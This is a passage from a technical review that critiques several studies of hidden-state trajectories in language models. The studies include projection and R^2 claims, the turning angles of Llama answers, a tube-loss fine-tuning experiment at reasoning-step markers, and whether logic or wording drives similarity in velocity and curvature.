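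The projection has the opposite effect. Carson and Reisizadeh kept the first 40 principal components, which held about half of the variance. They describe this as variance of the states in the main text but as variance of the jumps, a different quantity, in the appendix. The components with the most variance tend to contain the slow changes, while fast changes spread over many directions and are mostly lost. In the fluctuating example, removing the fast part completely would lower the turn at a spacing of 20 tokens from 115 to 100 degrees. Carson and Reisizadeh say that they chose 40 components for convenience and that the states aren't confined to them. The share of variance these components hold also depends on the texts. In a second dataset, of roughly 50-sentence texts about misinformation, 40 components held 87 percent.

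A single linear rule predicted the next sentence's state with an $R^2$ of 0.51. In an ablation, the full model, which projects the states and switches between four linear rules, reached 0.74. It reached 0.60 without the projection and 0.35 when each rule was only a fixed shift. The paper presents the lower score without the projection as evidence that the projection removes noise. But elsewhere it calculates $R^2$ on the projected states alone. If it did so here, the 0.74 covers only the half of the variance that the projection keeps, so the model explains about 37 percent of the total, and we can't compare the 0.74 with the 0.60.

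Much of this predictability doesn't require the path to move in a consistent direction. Suppose that successive sentence states have a correlation of 0.7 and otherwise vary at random. Predicting no change then gives an $R^2$ of 0.40, close to the reported 0.35, and predicting a partial return to the average gives 0.49, close to the reported 0.51. If the correlation shrank by the same factor with each additional sentence, the path would turn by about 99 degrees at each step, so the next sentence state can be predictable even when the path is crooked.

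### Paths through the model's own answers

Anderson studied answers written by two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to questions in law, science, mathematics and programming. The models always produced their most probable token, so each last-layer state determined the next token, unlike when a model reads text written by someone else, and the prompt determined the entire path. Anderson then ran each model over its finished answers and recorded the last-layer state at every token. Apart from rounding, these are the same states the model had while writing.

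A small disturbance can change the path much more when the model writes the text itself than when it reads a given text. *Chaos in reason* made tiny changes to the embeddings of a prompt and let a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model write its answers. The paths usually stayed together, and even moved closer, until the model first produced a different token, and then they jumped apart. Exponential growth, the usual sign of chaos, therefore fitted the distances between them poorly. This kind of jump couldn't have happened with a given text, because every run would have continued with the same tokens.

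Anderson's paths were about as crooked as those through given texts. The average cosine between successive steps was between −0.40 and −0.42 for every subject and both models, or a turn of about 114 or 115 degrees. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and feed-forward layers push the states in opposing directions. But those layers alternate through the depth of the model, not from token to token. If each state kept one fifth of the previous state's deviation from the average and the rest were new, the cosine would be −0.4 without any oscillation. The cosine is probably so uniform because most of a last-layer state is new at each token, whatever the subject.

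Anderson also measured each answer as a single step, from the end of the prompt to the end of the answer. In mathematics, these steps had an average cosine of about 0.95 with their common direction. The chat format ends every prompt with the same token, and most complete answers probably end with another shared token. The difference between these two tokens could produce the common direction, which is a simpler explanation than a shared route through the problem.

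The paper claims that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model, because the number of components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance falls from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. Anderson calculated this number from the states at the end of the prompts, before the model had written anything, so it describes the questions, not the path of reasoning. The value of 501 is also suspicious because it appears for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models, and each time it is 9.82 times the dimension of individual paths.

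### Training for straight reasoning steps

Yuan tested whether the tube loss works better at the ends of reasoning steps than at random tokens. Yuan fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in several ways on 6,132 solutions to competition mathematics problems, with a special marker token inserted between paragraphs, then measured the path from marker to marker in 3,400 other solutions. The error in the table is the squared error of predicting the next state by repeating the last step along the path, divided by the squared length of the state to be predicted.

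| Training | Angle with the same average cosine | Error of repeating the last step | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106° | 0.955 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 107° | 0.600 | 73.0% |
| Tube loss at random tokens | 72° | 0.226 | 66.9% |
| Tube loss at random markers | 11° | 0.010 | – |
| Tube loss at successive markers | 10° | 0.006 | 73.0% |
| Tube loss at successive markers, no next-token loss | 6° | 0.006 | 69.3% |

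Applying the loss at successive markers reduced the error 168-fold compared with the untrained model, while applying it at random tokens reduced it only fourfold. Yuan concludes that the sampling position is the critical variable. However, the test measured the path at the same positions where the loss had been applied in the marker versions, which put the random-token version at a disadvantage. A fairer control would insert the marker at arbitrary points, such as every 20 tokens. If the paths became just as straight, the gain would not depend on reasoning steps.

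At 10 degrees, repeating the last step works. We estimate from the table that predicting no movement would give an error of about 0.2, over 30 times the error of repeating the last step. For the untrained model and the random-token version, predicting no movement would still be better, as expected for angles above 60 degrees.

The straight path may have little to do with how the model solves problems. The marker is a new token with no fixed function, so the model could satisfy the penalty by recording something simple there, such as the number of steps so far. Accuracy was identical with and without the penalty, and the smoothness of a step barely helped in judging whether it was correct. However, the straight path carries some information about what comes next. When Yuan decoded the extrapolated states, their most probable next token matched the real state's 93.4 percent of the time, compared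 with 19.1 percent in the untrained model. We would learn more by also decoding the current marker's state, since many steps may begin with the same few words.

The first two rows also bear on the geodesic hypothesis. If Anderson's 114-degree turn came from a steady drift hidden by noise, it would fall to about 35 degrees when sampled every 10 tokens and about 18 degrees when sampled every 20. Yuan's models still turned by 106 or 107 degrees per reasoning step without the penalty. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that ordinary models don't follow a straight path hidden by token-level noise.

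### Logic, topic and wording

*The Geometry of Reasoning* proposes that reasoning is a smooth flow in which logic controls the velocity. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps in symbols, then to express each one in 20 topics and four languages. Models from the Qwen and Llama families read these texts, and the researchers averaged the last-layer states over each step. They compared the positions and velocities (the steps between averages) by cosine, and the Menger curvatures by correlation. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average similarities were:

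| Texts that share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with the sentences shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In all six models, hidden states move more similarly for two texts with the same logic than for two texts on the same topic, so shared topic doesn't explain the similarity. But the controls don't separate logic from wording. In one published example, the weather and finance versions both begin with an "if" sentence, which in the weather version is "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop". In both, the third step starts with "For any", the fourth is a short statement of fact, and later steps cite earlier ones by number. Moving from a long general rule to a short fact could change the state in a similar way whatever the argument. Shuffling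 the sentences doesn't separate logic from wording either, because it disrupts the order of sentence forms along with the logic.

Sentence length is especially likely to distort curvature, because the researchers didn't rescale the steps. The average over a short sentence is noisier than the average over a long one, so the steps to and from the short sentence tend to be longer and the Menger curvature lower. Two texts with the same pattern of long and short sentences could therefore have correlated curvatures even if their logic had no effect on the model.

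The evidence for a smooth flow is weaker still. The paper accepts that nobody can verify smoothness in discrete text, but it reports as support that step lengths show no abrupt jumps across six answers to one problem. Steps between independent points in a high-dimensional space are also nearly equal in length, so a path could lack abrupt jumps without being smooth.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) nevertheless uses curvature similarity to measure how consistently a model reasons. It finds that curvature stays stable in BERT as arguments get longer but drifts in Qwen, and attributes the difference to BERT's access to the whole text. To interpret this result, we would need to know how much of the similarity comes from wording. Researchers could write the same argument with different sentence forms ("B follows whenever A holds" in place of "If A, then B") and different arguments with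 matching forms and lengths. If texts with the same argument still had more similar velocity and curvature, the case that these measures reflect logic would be much stronger.
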